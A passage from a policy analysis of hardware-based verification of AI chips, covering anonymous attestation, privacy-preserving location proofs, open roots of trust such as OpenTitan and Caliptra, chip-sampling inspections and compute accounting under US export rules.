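If BIS leaked a cloud company's records, the company might lose business. Under an agreement between rivals, the same records could help one side plan an attack on the other, since a map of data centers is also a list of targets for sabotage or missiles. Cluster sizes and training schedules would help a government estimate when its rival might have a stronger model, which is useful to both military planners and competing companies.

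People can also give away locations by accident. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) notes that bodyguards using the fitness app Strava exposed the movements of heads of state. Chip reports could similarly expose a government's secret data center if it appeared in the same records as ordinary commercial sites.

Some of these facts are hard to hide anyway. A very large data center is difficult to conceal from a satellite, and Baker and colleagues include satellite images among the supplements to verification. Secrecy is more valuable for smaller military sites, the number of chips in a building and what those chips are doing. The parties also can't keep every site secret, because each needs some way to tell the other's declared data centers from hidden ones.

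### Proving a chip is genuine without naming it

Nvidia's attestation service identifies every chip it checks, and Nvidia sets no fixed deadline for deleting the records. The designers of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many ordinary computers, faced the same privacy problem years ago.

An early solution relied on a "Privacy Certificate Authority", which *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes as a third party that completes the attestation of a machine's identity. AI chips could use such an authority to get a different pseudonym for each verifier. A chip would create a new key for Beijing, prove to the authority that the chip was genuine, and receive a certificate for the key that omitted the chip's serial number. It would use a different key for Switzerland, so the two verifiers couldn't match their records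 by comparing keys. But the authority could link all of a chip's keys, and the parties would have to agree on who ran the authority.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) removes the need for an authority that can link a chip's replies. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which *Trust but Verify* (2021) defines as a way to convince someone that you know a solution without revealing anything else about it. The main steps, as *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017) sets them out for a TPM, would work like this for an AI chip:

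1. **Join:** an issuer confirms that the chip is genuine and gives it a credential.
2. **Challenge:** a verifier sends the chip a new random number.
3. **Proof:** the chip disguises its credential in a new way and proves that it holds a valid one. The proof works only for that random number.
4. **Check:** the verifier accepts or rejects the proof. It learns that a member of the group replied, but not which one.

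With direct anonymous attestation (DAA), even the issuer can't link a signature to a chip, according to *Scrappy* (2023). This differs from an ordinary group signature, where a manager can find out who signed.

DAA has been available in TPMs since version 1.2 (*Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems*, 2019). Intel used a related scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), to attest protected software on its processors. But Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on April 2, 2025, and its newer products support only ordinary signatures. A likely reason is that companies attesting servers in their own data centers have little need for anonymity. If so, chipmakers probably won't offer anonymous attestation for AI chips on their own.

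There is also no finished internet standard for Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA). *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) fitted DAA into the IETF's attestation roles, but the draft expired in September 2026.

Anonymous signatures also lose much of their value if the data sent with them can identify the chip. Fleet Intelligence reports each chip's lifetime total of memory errors, which can only rise. If one pseudonym's total is 317 on Monday and another's is 318 on Tuesday, both may well belong to the same chip. Anyone who can run a test program on the chip might also recognize it by its hardware timing, which Alpay and Alpay treat as a form of identity. A report meant to be anonymous should therefore leave out readings like the error total, and operators shouldn't let verifiers run programs of their choice.

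### Catching double counting

Suppose the United States declares 10,000 chips in Virginia but secretly moves 9,000 of them elsewhere. If replies are completely anonymous, the remaining 1,000 chips could each answer ten times, and Chinese inspectors would count 10,000 valid replies.

A one-time tag prevents this. Some versions of DAA let a chip combine its secret with a label, known as a basename. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) explains that verifiers can link two messages from the same signer only if both use the same basename, and uses this property to limit how often an anonymous user can submit data. For AI chips, the label could be the date of the check. In a common design, the chip calculates

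tag = *b*^*s* mod *p*

Here *b* is a number derived from the label, *s* is the chip's secret, *p* is a fixed prime number, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. In a toy example with *p* = 23, let *b* be 2 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday:

| Chip | Secret | Monday's tag | Tuesday's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 13 | 3 |

If chip A answers ten times on Monday, it produces the tag 9 each time and is counted once. On Tuesday its tag is different. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly recover the secret or match Monday's tags to Tuesday's. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the chip used the secret behind its credential, so it can't make up a second tag for the same day.

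The choice of label determines who can track a chip and for how long:

- "China" would give the chip a lasting pseudonym with Chinese verifiers.
- "China, June 1" would give it a new tag each day that other verifiers couldn't match to their own.
- "June 1" would produce the same tag for every verifier that day, so they could tell if a chip had answered at two sites.

Daily labels shared by all verifiers are best for counting chips under an agreement. Verifiers should check every site within the same few hours, so that nobody can drive a chip counted in Virginia to Ohio and have it counted again. Chips should also reject expired labels. Otherwise, a verifier could request a chip's Monday tag again on Tuesday and match it to the one collected on Monday.

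Tags could help with inspections too. Avellar proposes that BIS choose chips at random by serial number and require owners to send them to an American embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A rival that received only anonymous replies couldn't request chips by serial number, but it could pick 20 of that day's tags. The operator, which can privately record which machine produced each tag, would show inspectors those machines and have the machines produce the tags again.

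### Excluding stolen and retired chips

A tag shows that a chip answered only once, but it doesn't show whether the chip belongs where it is. If a thief extracts a chip's secret and investigators recover that secret, they can add it to a revocation list. Verifiers then calculate the tag each listed secret would produce and reject any reply with a matching tag.

A chip stolen intact is harder to exclude because nobody has a copy of its secret. EPID could do it with one of the privacy-preserving revocation features that *CACTI* (2020) mentions. The revocation list could include a signature the missing chip had made earlier, and every responding chip would have to prove that it hadn't made that signature. The owner would therefore need to have kept an old signed reply from the missing chip.

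Each listed signature adds work to every reply. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a country with a million chips would retire 4,500 a year. Some retired chips might still be able to reply from a storeroom, so operators should erase their credentials under supervision where possible and list the rest. An issuer could also renew credentials each year for chips still in service, which would keep the list from growing indefinitely.

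The list itself could become a way to track chips. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes a remedy in which the authority recalculates the entries for each period, so verifiers can't follow a revoked device from one period to the next.

Revocation wouldn't catch most smuggling, because a chip diverted from Malaysia to China is genuine and its buyer is unlikely to report it missing. BIS needs a chip's identity to find out who sold it and where its license allows it to be. BIS should therefore keep receiving replies that identify the chip, while a rival could receive anonymous replies from the same chips.

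### Proving a location without revealing it

An anonymous signature doesn't hide where a reply came from. The landmark server receives the sender's internet address, and several servers can combine their timings to estimate the chip's position. An operator could hide the address by sending replies through a relay, but each millisecond this adds would widen the distance limit by 100 km.

To limit disclosure, a neutral party could measure the chip's location and sign the result. The operator could keep the result private and use a zero-knowledge proof to show the rival only that the chip was in an allowed region, though the neutral party would know more. In *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) evaluated a protocol for connected devices that lets users choose how much location information to disclose. They consider it suitable for services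 that can tolerate delay, as a daily chip check could.

Girish and colleagues go further by hiding the position even from the servers that do the timing. They give proving that a GPU is in an American data center as one possible use. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The chip picks an encryption key and commits to it, which is like putting the key in a sealed envelope.
2. The servers send timed challenges that cover every position the chip might claim.
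3. The chip answers the challenges for its real position and encrypts the answers. It also sends dummy messages timed as if it were at all the other positions, so the servers receive the same pattern wherever it is.
4. The chip proves that its key would unlock valid answers for a position in the allowed region, without revealing the key or the position.

The dummy messages don't need to contain correct answers, so the chip can send them before the challenges arrive. This lets it appear close to a distant server without breaking the speed limit that timing checks rely on.

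The method is still theoretical. Girish and colleagues assume exact clocks and signals that travel at a fixed speed, but real networks have detours and delays. The amount of work also grows with the number of possible positions. Their privacy guarantee holds against servers that follow the rules but study the replies, but a hostile intelligence agency might send irregular challenges to learn more.

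The simplest version, which uses ordinary signals, is secure only against a single cheating device. Two devices in different places could cooperate to fool it, so it would fail if someone extracted a chip's key and put copies in decoys. The quantum versions could resist some groups of cheating devices, but the chip's site would need quantum equipment.

A location proof must also be valid only for the check the chip made it for, or an operator might reuse it elsewhere. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) classifies weaknesses of this kind.

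For export enforcement, the allowed region might be every country the chip's license allows. Under an agreement, "somewhere in the United States" would be too broad, because chips in a secret data center there would pass. The proof should show that each chip is at one of the declared sites, without revealing which one.

### Reporting totals instead of individual chips

An operator could collect all the replies from a site and send a rival only the total, with a proof that it had that many valid replies, each with a different tag, approved firmware and a permitted location. It could also send the day's tags, which would let the rival check for duplicates at other sites without learning anything lasting about the chips.

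Nobody appears to have built a system like this for AI chips, and combining thousands of proofs would take a lot of computing. For chips already in use, the parties could instead put a sealed counting server in each data center. It would check replies that identify each chip, delete duplicates and release only the total. Both governments would have to examine the server's hardware and software, and inspectors would have to make sure the operator couldn't alter it or copy its records.

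| Method | What it hides from a rival | How far it has come | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms for each verifier | Serial numbers | In the design of early TPMs | The certificate authority can link the pseudonyms |
| Anonymous group attestation | Which chip answered | Available in TPMs; Intel closed its own service in 2025 | Network data and other readings can identify the chip |
| Zero-knowledge location proof | Where in the allowed region the chip is | Evaluated for connected devices; the version that hides the location from timing servers is only theory | Copied keys can defeat it |
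| Proved total | Records of individual chips | Proposed for AI chips | Changes in the total can reveal a site's size |

The last weakness is that changes in the totals can reveal the size of individual sites. If the American total fell from 500,000 to 490,000 chips on the day a storm cut power to one data center, Beijing could infer that the site held about 10,000 chips. Rounding totals to the nearest 50,000 would hide that change, but it could also hide the removal of thousands of chips. The parties could round the published figure and have the sealed servers raise an alarm if the exact total fell by more than an agreed amount.

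### One site, three reports

Suppose an American operator declares a site with 10,000 chips (6,000 Hopper and 4,000 Blackwell) and moves 2,000 of the 10,000 a month later. China receives one of three kinds of report.

| | Full record | Pseudonymous records | Proved count |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator sends | Everything in Fleet Intelligence | A lasting pseudonym, the chip's generation and a pass or fail for each chip | A total, with proof that the chips are genuine, approved and at a declared site |
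| What China learns on the first day | Each chip's identity, network address, software and activity | That there are 6,000 Hopper and 4,000 Blackwell chips | That there are 10,000 chips |
| What it learns after the move | Which chips left and, if their new site reports, where they went | Which 2,000 pseudonyms disappeared | That the total is now 8,000 |
| How it can choose a chip to inspect | By serial number | By pseudonym | By that day's tag, if the operator sends the tags |

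With the full record, China might see all 10,000 chips become much busier on March 3 and stay that way for 70 days. It could reasonably conclude that the operator was training a large model, and estimate the model's scale from the type of chip. Pseudonymous records wouldn't show this unless they included usage data, but they would still show when the operator added chips, repaired them or switched them off.

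The proved count reveals the least, but it is also the least helpful when something goes wrong. If 9,700 of a site's 10,000 chips answer every day for a week, China can't tell whether the same 300 are broken or the operator is moving a different 300 each day. An agreement could start with counts and require pseudonymous records for a limited time if more than 1 percent of a site's chips failed to answer. This would protect routine operations while letting inspectors investigate problems.

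### What to build into the root of trust

Most of these choices can wait until the parties negotiate an agreement, when they could choose the issuer, labels and revocation rules. Intel gave EPID devices their keys either at the factory or when the devices joined a group, so AI chips could also receive anonymous credentials after sale. The issuer could use the existing device key to confirm that a chip is genuine, and keep a list so that each chip joins only once.

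The chip does need some features from the start if it is to make anonymous replies that a rival can trust:

- **A separate secret for tags.** As with the device key, ordinary firmware must not be able to read it, and a random value supplied by the owner would help keep it from the manufacturer, which could otherwise calculate every tag and identify the chips.
- **A secret that stays the same.** If reinstalling the firmware gave the chip a new one, the operator might be able to enroll the chip twice and count it as two.
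- **Spare capacity in the security processor.** Zero-knowledge proofs take more work than ordinary signatures. The method should be updatable, because researchers are still developing versions of DAA that would resist quantum computers.

Commerce could add these features to the list of silicon requests it should publish by the end of 2027, which already includes the clock a chip would need to reject expired labels. Export checks could continue to use the identified device key. In the meantime, Commerce could keep usage and power readings out of the mandatory report and set a deadline for verifiers to delete any they receive. The vendor could still keep the signed evidence needed to audit its verdicts.

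## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

Commerce also has to decide how much outsiders may learn about the checks themselves. Enforcement officials have good reason to keep some details from smugglers, because a smuggler who knows which machines inspectors will open can prepare those machines. But a rival government has no reason to trust a mechanism it can't examine, especially one its opponent designed. Officials can usually meet both needs by publishing how a check works while keeping secret when, where and on whom they use it.

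### What has to stay secret

In an 1883 paper on military cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system "must not require secrecy" and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Cryptographers usually simplify Kerckhoffs's principle to say that only the keys should need to be secret. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) applies the principle to chips.

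Ping-based location verification meets that standard. A smuggler who has read the code still can't make a reply travel faster than light or sign it without the device key. If the check depended on hidden code, a single leak could defeat it on every chip.

The principle works less well for decisions about which chips to inspect. Suppose an operator has replaced 100 of a site's 10,000 chips with decoys, and inspectors examine 200 chips at random. They have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one decoy. If the operator sees the list of selected chips a day early, it can replace any decoys on the list with genuine chips, and the chance falls to zero.

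The threshold for an investigation is similar. If BIS acted only when more than 2 percent of a site's chips stopped responding, an operator who knew this could divert 150 of the 10,000 without prompting a visit. Hidden GPS trackers also depend on secrecy, since smugglers know that trackers exist but not which shipments contain them.

Keeping these choices secret needn't weaken a rival's trust in the evidence. Beijing doesn't need the American inspection list, because an agreement could let it draw its own sample and apply its own thresholds to the same signed replies. BIS could also show that it had followed a fixed plan by publishing a digital fingerprint of its inspection schedule in January and the schedule itself in December. Anyone could then confirm that the two matched.

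Newly discovered flaws also need temporary secrecy. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, withheld identifying details of flaws they had found in several roots of trust while the projects prepared repairs. An agreement should set a deadline for disclosing such flaws, so that neither side can use an unrepaired flaw as an excuse to keep its code closed.

### Proprietary, inspectable and open designs

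Chipmakers have mostly ignored Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. According to Bellemare, they commonly add unnecessary elements to a chip's design to confuse anyone who tries to reverse-engineer it. The Commerce Department could accept a proprietary design, require one that chosen reviewers can inspect, or favor an open one.

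| Design | Who can examine it | What speaks for it | Main weakness between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The maker and any auditors it hires | It protects trade secrets and needs no negotiation | The other side has only the maker's word and what it can learn by taking chips apart |
| Inspectable under agreement | Specialists chosen by each government | It limits who sees the design | Everyone else has to trust a small number of reviewers |
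| Open | Anyone | Neutral countries and independent researchers can look for flaws | Attackers can study it too, and nobody can undo publication |

A proprietary design is good enough for export enforcement because BIS can demand answers from an American manufacturer. Mutual verification needs a design that both rival countries can at least inspect, and any neutral country that runs a verifier should have the same access.

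Reviewers who inspect the code also need the tools that turn it into firmware, so that they can build the firmware themselves and compare its fingerprint with the one the chips report. If the fingerprints differ, the chips may be running something the reviewers never saw. The maker therefore has to set up its tools so that the same code always produces identical firmware.

### What Nvidia, OpenTitan and Caliptra publish

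Nvidia publishes the code for its Fleet Intelligence monitoring agent but keeps the layers beneath it closed. Those layers include Nvidia's own firmware and, according to *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (Menting, 2025), a proprietary root of trust for each family of chips. Nvidia also runs the cloud service that receives the agent's data.

Open agent code therefore helps a customer who wants to know what leaves the server. It helps a rival government much less, because that government would want to know how the chip produced its measurements and whether the firmware could falsify them.

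OpenTitan, by contrast, is an open root of trust, a small security chip that a manufacturer can place beside a main processor. An independent nonprofit, lowRISC, maintains the project. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), anyone can review and test the design, buy the chip from a supplier, or have it made. More than 40,000 tests run on the design every night and exercise over 90 percent of it. That is a high standard for testing, but the tests don't necessarily find 90 percent of the flaws.

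According to OpenTitan, the Taiwanese company Nuvoton started producing the chip in February 2025. The chip reached customers in Chromebook laptops in March 2026. At that time, Google expected to deploy it in its data centers later that year.

Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip would need, because designers build it into a larger chip. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, the project publishes the code, documentation, test results and test programs for every release. The complete version has about 1.64 million logic gates, 62 percent of which handle cryptography and keys. The Open Compute Project puts its area at about a quarter of a square millimeter, or roughly 0.03 percent of an H100. Outside specialists could plausibly review a block of that size in full.

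The evidence of where Caliptra has shipped is less specific. The Open Compute Project lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed adopters, and TechRadar reported in 2025 that Caliptra 2.0 was part of the security system for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Menting found in December 2025 that no vendor had yet announced a specific product line that used it. By November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues counted Caliptra among the open roots of trust in production.

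| Project | What is public | Where it is in use | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | The host agent's code | Servers with Nvidia's Hopper and newer chips | The cloud service, the chip's firmware and its root of trust |
| OpenTitan | The chip's logic, firmware, tests and documentation | Chromebooks | Analog circuits and other parts specific to the manufacturer |
| Caliptra | The block's logic, firmware, tests and validation results | Data center chips | Analog circuits, physical protections and setup at the factory |

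Caliptra's closed parts matter a great deal to a rival. The specification calls security during manufacturing critical, because someone could steal a chip's secret when the factory installs it, but leaves that security to each manufacturer. It also does not cover attacks in which someone opens the chip and strips away its layers, which a Chinese or American state laboratory could attempt.

Publishing the code also doesn't give everyone a say in how it changes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that anyone may contribute, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and control the use of the name. Three American companies could therefore approve a change that Beijing opposed. The license lets anyone copy and modify the code, so rival governments could agree on one release and maintain it jointly. They would then have to write their own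 fixes or review the main project's.

### Why a published design is not enough

Even if Nvidia adopted Caliptra, an open root of trust, Beijing wouldn't know that a chip in Virginia matched the published design. The designer could have added a secret function, or the factory could have altered the circuits. Baker and colleagues warn of a simpler trick, in which a perfect copy of Caliptra signs reports while a hidden processor controls what the chip runs.

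Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips:

- Security hardware has a mixed record, although some products have improved. Publicly known methods of breaking into iPhones, for example, now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for years.
- Companies seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel said its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware flaws it discovered in 2024.
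- Stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release.
- A rival may trust neither the designer nor the factory.
- The people operating the chips may be trying to defeat them.
- Makers usually can't repair hardware after they have built it.

Baker and colleagues' response has four stages: disclose the design, confirm that the chips match it, test it for flaws and repair or work around any that turn up. Confirming the match is the hardest stage for hardware. One approach is to destroy a random sample of chips:

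1. Inspectors choose chips from those already installed.
2. A laboratory removes each chip's layers one by one and photographs them with an electron microscope.
3. Software compares the images with the layout the maker disclosed.
4. Software then works out what circuit the layout forms and compares it with the published logic.

The images should cover the boot ROM, since a malicious version could hide itself from every later check.

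How many chips inspectors must destroy depends on how many a cheat has altered. If the images always reveal an alteration, then

chance of finding an altered chip = 1 − (1 − share altered)^(number of chips examined)

The table shows the sample needed for a 95 percent chance and the cost of the chips, assuming $30,000 each as Baker and colleagues do.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy | Cost of the chips |
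|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1 percent | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | $90 million |

A secret function in every chip is the easiest kind to detect, since examining one chip could expose it. Chinese officials suspected this kind of backdoor in the H20. Sampling is much less suited to finding a few altered chips, but a violation that needed thousands of chips would be hard to hide by altering only a few.

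The sample must come from the chips whose reports the rival relies on. If Chinese inspectors examined only chips sold in China, a designer could send unaltered chips there and altered ones to Virginia. The inspectors would need to choose the Virginia chips themselves and watch them until the laboratory had finished examining them.

The work can be slow, because modern chips have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, so that the laboratory can scan all the layers at once. A full scan of a 100-layer chip would use up 100 chips, worth $3 million. The copies would also have to be identical, so the method suits a search for a backdoor in every chip but not for a few altered ones. Scanning only the security block would save time, but inspectors would have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip to rule out a decoy.

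X-ray methods might eventually let inspectors examine chips without destroying them, though Bellemare cites work that described this research as early-stage. Inspectors could also watch the chips being made, but they would need the consent of the factory's government and would still need to know that the factory was using the disclosed layout.

Laboratories can test a finished chip for weaknesses even when they can't confirm every circuit. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes such testing of the manufactured OpenTitan chip by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, in cooperation with Google and lowRISC. Rivals could commission the same tests on any root of trust they planned to share.

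### Trade secrets and easier attacks

Chipmakers can object that disclosure gives their work to competitors. Baker and colleagues accept that verification might require significant disclosures, but reply that chipmakers would gain from greater confidence in their products and that much of the leading AI chip technology has reportedly been stolen already. The argument from theft is weak because publication would reach every competitor, while a stolen copy may reach only one.

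Makers would need to disclose only the security block and its connections. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are competitors but develop Caliptra together, which suggests that they don't regard a basic root of trust as their main advantage. Nvidia's participation doesn't mean it will give up its own design, though, as Menting thinks it wants to keep both options available.

Reviewers may also be able to compare designs without seeing them. A protected computer could hold the maker's layout and the laboratory's images, and report only whether they match. Baker and colleagues point out that both sides must already trust that computer for other reasons. They couldn't run this comparison on the chip under review, but they could run it on a much simpler machine that both had inspected.

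The other objection is that open designs help attackers, as *SYNFI* (2022) acknowledges in its analysis of OpenTitan. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that examined OpenTitan, Caliptra and a third open project. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security flaws. Some of these were missing protections, which an attacker might need other tools to exploit. Scanning one part of Caliptra cost about $8 to $180, depending on the AI model.

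Defenders can use the same system, and maintainers ran it on more than 800 proposed code changes in four months. But one scan isn't enough. In a test on 34 known flaws, the system found 17 with the better of two models and 10 with the other. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned the same code five times, 16 of the 25 issues they counted appeared in only one scan. An attacker who keeps looking may therefore find something the defenders missed.

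If a company publishes its design several months before manufacture, outsiders can find flaws while the company can still correct the boot ROM and circuits. If it publishes only after the chips are on sale, attackers can search for flaws that nobody can repair. Five of the 64 confirmed flaws were in the code for OpenTitan's circuits.

A company could run these scans privately and keep its code closed. That may be the safest choice against ordinary criminals, who might never obtain the code. It offers less protection against a state that can steal the design or take the chip apart. It also gives a rival no independent evidence that the company looked hard enough. Outside review can supply some of that evidence. For example, Microsoft commissioned the NCC Group review of Caliptra, and the results are public.

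For the first mandate, Commerce should favor an open root of trust in new chips and require makers to preserve the designs of older ones. Publishing a design can't be undone, but a company that preserves one can still publish it later if an agreement calls for it.

### Wording that keeps disclosure possible

An overly broad confidentiality clause could prevent a later agreement from using chips that are technically suitable. If a rule protected all "information about verification mechanisms," for example, officials could withhold the method as well as the inspection list. Commerce could use narrower wording:

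1. "The manufacturer shall publish the method by which a covered chip answers a check and the format of its answer."
2. "The Department may withhold inspection targets and dates, and the thresholds for opening an investigation."
3. "The manufacturer shall keep the source code and build tools for each firmware release, and the design and layout of each chip's security functions, for ten years after the last sale."
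4. "The manufacturer shall not agree to any contract term that would prevent it from showing these materials to reviewers designated by the United States under an international agreement."
5. "No sales contract or software license may forbid the owner of a covered chip to examine it or surrender it for testing."

The fourth clause addresses a problem that would be hard to fix later. A chip may contain components licensed from other companies, and its layout may depend on confidential information from the factory. If the contracts covering these forbid disclosure, the designer could have no right to show the chip to reviewers, even if it were willing to. The clause should take effect before designers sign contracts for the next generation of chips. Companies would have to renegotiate existing contracts, and Commerce could give them time to do so.

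The third clause would also help export enforcement. If someone discovers in 2030 that firmware from 2027 could sign false locations, investigators will need the old code to work out which reports they can still rely on. If the company has deleted the code or lost the tools, it might be unable to help.

Commerce might doubt that an export rule can require the fourth and fifth clauses, since their main benefit would come under a later agreement. The US government could instead include them in its own contracts to buy AI chips or rent computing power. That would cover fewer chips at first, but a designer that sold the same model to everyone would need to secure the disclosure rights only once.

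## Growing from location checks to compute accounting

Even a perfect location check can establish only where a chip is. It can't show who is using the chip, how heavily it is being used or what it is computing. An agreement to limit AI training would depend on all three, as American export rules have since November 2026.

Compute accounting means measuring how much computation chips have done, and for whom. Workload verification means checking what kind of computation it was, such as training a new model or answering users' questions.

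### The right place and the wrong user

For years a Chinese company could lawfully rent computing power from chips it couldn't lawfully import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS repeated this position in 2014.

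The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

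Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s, all properly licensed, and the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company rents 2,000 of them. Every chip would pass every location check. But the subsidiary would have access to about 32 million TPP, so the operator would need a new license. To enforce the rule, BIS would have to find out:

- who ultimately owns the customer;
- how much computing power the customer can use, including at any linked data centers;
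- whether the customer is running a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, because the rule exempts these.

Under the exemption, whether the operator needs the license depends on the workload. The operator would not need it if the Shanghai company used its 2,000 chips to recommend products. If the company later switched the same chips to training a language model, the operator would need the license even though the chips had not moved, because the rule also covers changes of use after export.

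For now, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on paperwork. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. Some of these checks will always need company records, since a chip cannot detect that a Singapore firm has a parent company in Shanghai. But a chip could provide evidence of how much computation it did under a particular customer's account, which the operator might otherwise misstate.

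### What a registry and a location can establish

Compute accounting starts with a chip registry, a record of which chips exist, where they are and who uses them. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep such a record, with the location and "current end-user" of each exported chip. "Current end-user" is ambiguous when chips are rented. In the Malaysian example, it could mean the data center operator, the Singapore subsidiary or the company in Shanghai. Commerce should record the owner, the operator and any large customer separately.

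With a registry, officials can begin to estimate how much computation a site has done:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilization × time

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. The peak rate is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilization is the share of that rate it actually achieves, averaged over the period. For 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the calculation is

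10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The registry lists the number of chips and their model, which determine the peak rate. Regular location checks show that the chips were at the site for 90 days. Neither shows how heavily the chips were used, so a cautious verifier has to assume 100 percent utilization, which gives 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The true figure could be anything from zero to that number.

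If an agreement limited training runs to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the operator in this example would be well within the limit, but a rival couldn't tell. The site would exceed the limit if its utilization averaged more than 64 percent.

The upper bound is more useful for small sites. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a site with fewer than about 3,170 of these chips could not reach the limit in a year, even if every chip ran at full speed the whole time. Inspectors could leave such sites alone, provided that several weren't working together. Baker and colleagues also focus on large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips used for multiple months.

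The bound also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the verifier used the 16-bit rate and the operator trained in 8-bit, the calculated maximum of 7.8 × 10²⁵ would be about half the true maximum. An agreement would need to state which operations count and use the chip's fastest rate for them.

A more serious weakness is that the estimate leaves out chips missing from the registry. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China was 660,000 H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips could do as much work as 66 sites like the one in the example. Counting operations precisely at declared sites is of little use if the registry omits that many chips.

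### The hardware each further step needs

The table sets out what officials would need to go beyond the upper bound. Most of the protected features would be new.

| Step | Hardware provision | What exists | Could ordinary telemetry serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A device key that ties each entry to a real chip | Device keys on Hopper and newer Nvidia chips | Sales records can start a registry, but can't show that a chip is still there |
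| Chip-hours | Secure time | Ordinary clocks, which the server's owner can change | Only to produce leads |
| Operations performed | Protected counters and signed logs | Counters for tuning software; signed measurements of firmware, but not of use | Yes, from an honest operator |
| Chips in one training run | Link identity | Some networking equipment can attest its identity | Only if the operator hasn't edited the records |
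| Kind of workload | Memory for workload samples | Ordinary memory, with no protected sampling system | It can suggest the kind of work, but a careful operator could imitate another kind |

Telemetry means the routine readings a data center collects about its machines, such as the unsigned usage figures in Fleet Intelligence. Having the chip sign these figures afterward wouldn't help, because it would only be signing numbers the host had supplied.

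Even an unaltered utilization reading can overstate how much computation a chip did, because monitoring tools commonly define utilization as the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip waiting for data from memory could show 100 percent while doing a small fraction of the operations it could perform. The formula needs the fraction of peak arithmetic, which requires more detailed counters to measure.

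Telemetry is still useful for export enforcement. BIS could compare it with customers' invoices and electricity bills, then investigate data centers where the records disagree. But a rival government should treat the telemetry as a claim by the operator.

### Counting hours and operations

Ten thousand chips running for 90 days accumulate 21.6 million chip-hours. A daily signed reply shows that a chip was on when it answered, but not what happened during the rest of the day. A clock that the owner can't reset would show the total hours the chip had been on. If the chips had been on for only 60 of the 90 days, the upper bound on their computation would fall from 7.8 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

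A protected counter of operations would be far more valuable, because the verifier could subtract the reading at the start of a period from the reading at the end and would not need to know the utilization or the time. In the worked example, each chip's counter would rise by about 3.1 × 10²¹. If readings were frequent, the verifier could also date them with its own clock and rely less on the chip's.

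AI chips already have counters that help programmers diagnose slow software. Software on the server can usually start, stop or reset these counters, so they are unsuitable as evidence. A counter for compute accounting would have to run all the time, distinguish between number formats and accept commands only from the chip's security processor.

The counter would also have to be large enough not to run out. A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would fill it in about five hours. If it counted in millions of operations, it would last almost 600 years.

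Power cuts are harder to deal with. If the counter returned to zero whenever the chip restarted, an operator could erase the record of a day's work by switching the chip off. The chip could sign its reading every few minutes and save the log on the server's disk, but the operator might delete the latest entries before restarting. A count of restarts, kept where the operator can't reset it, would reveal that entries were missing.

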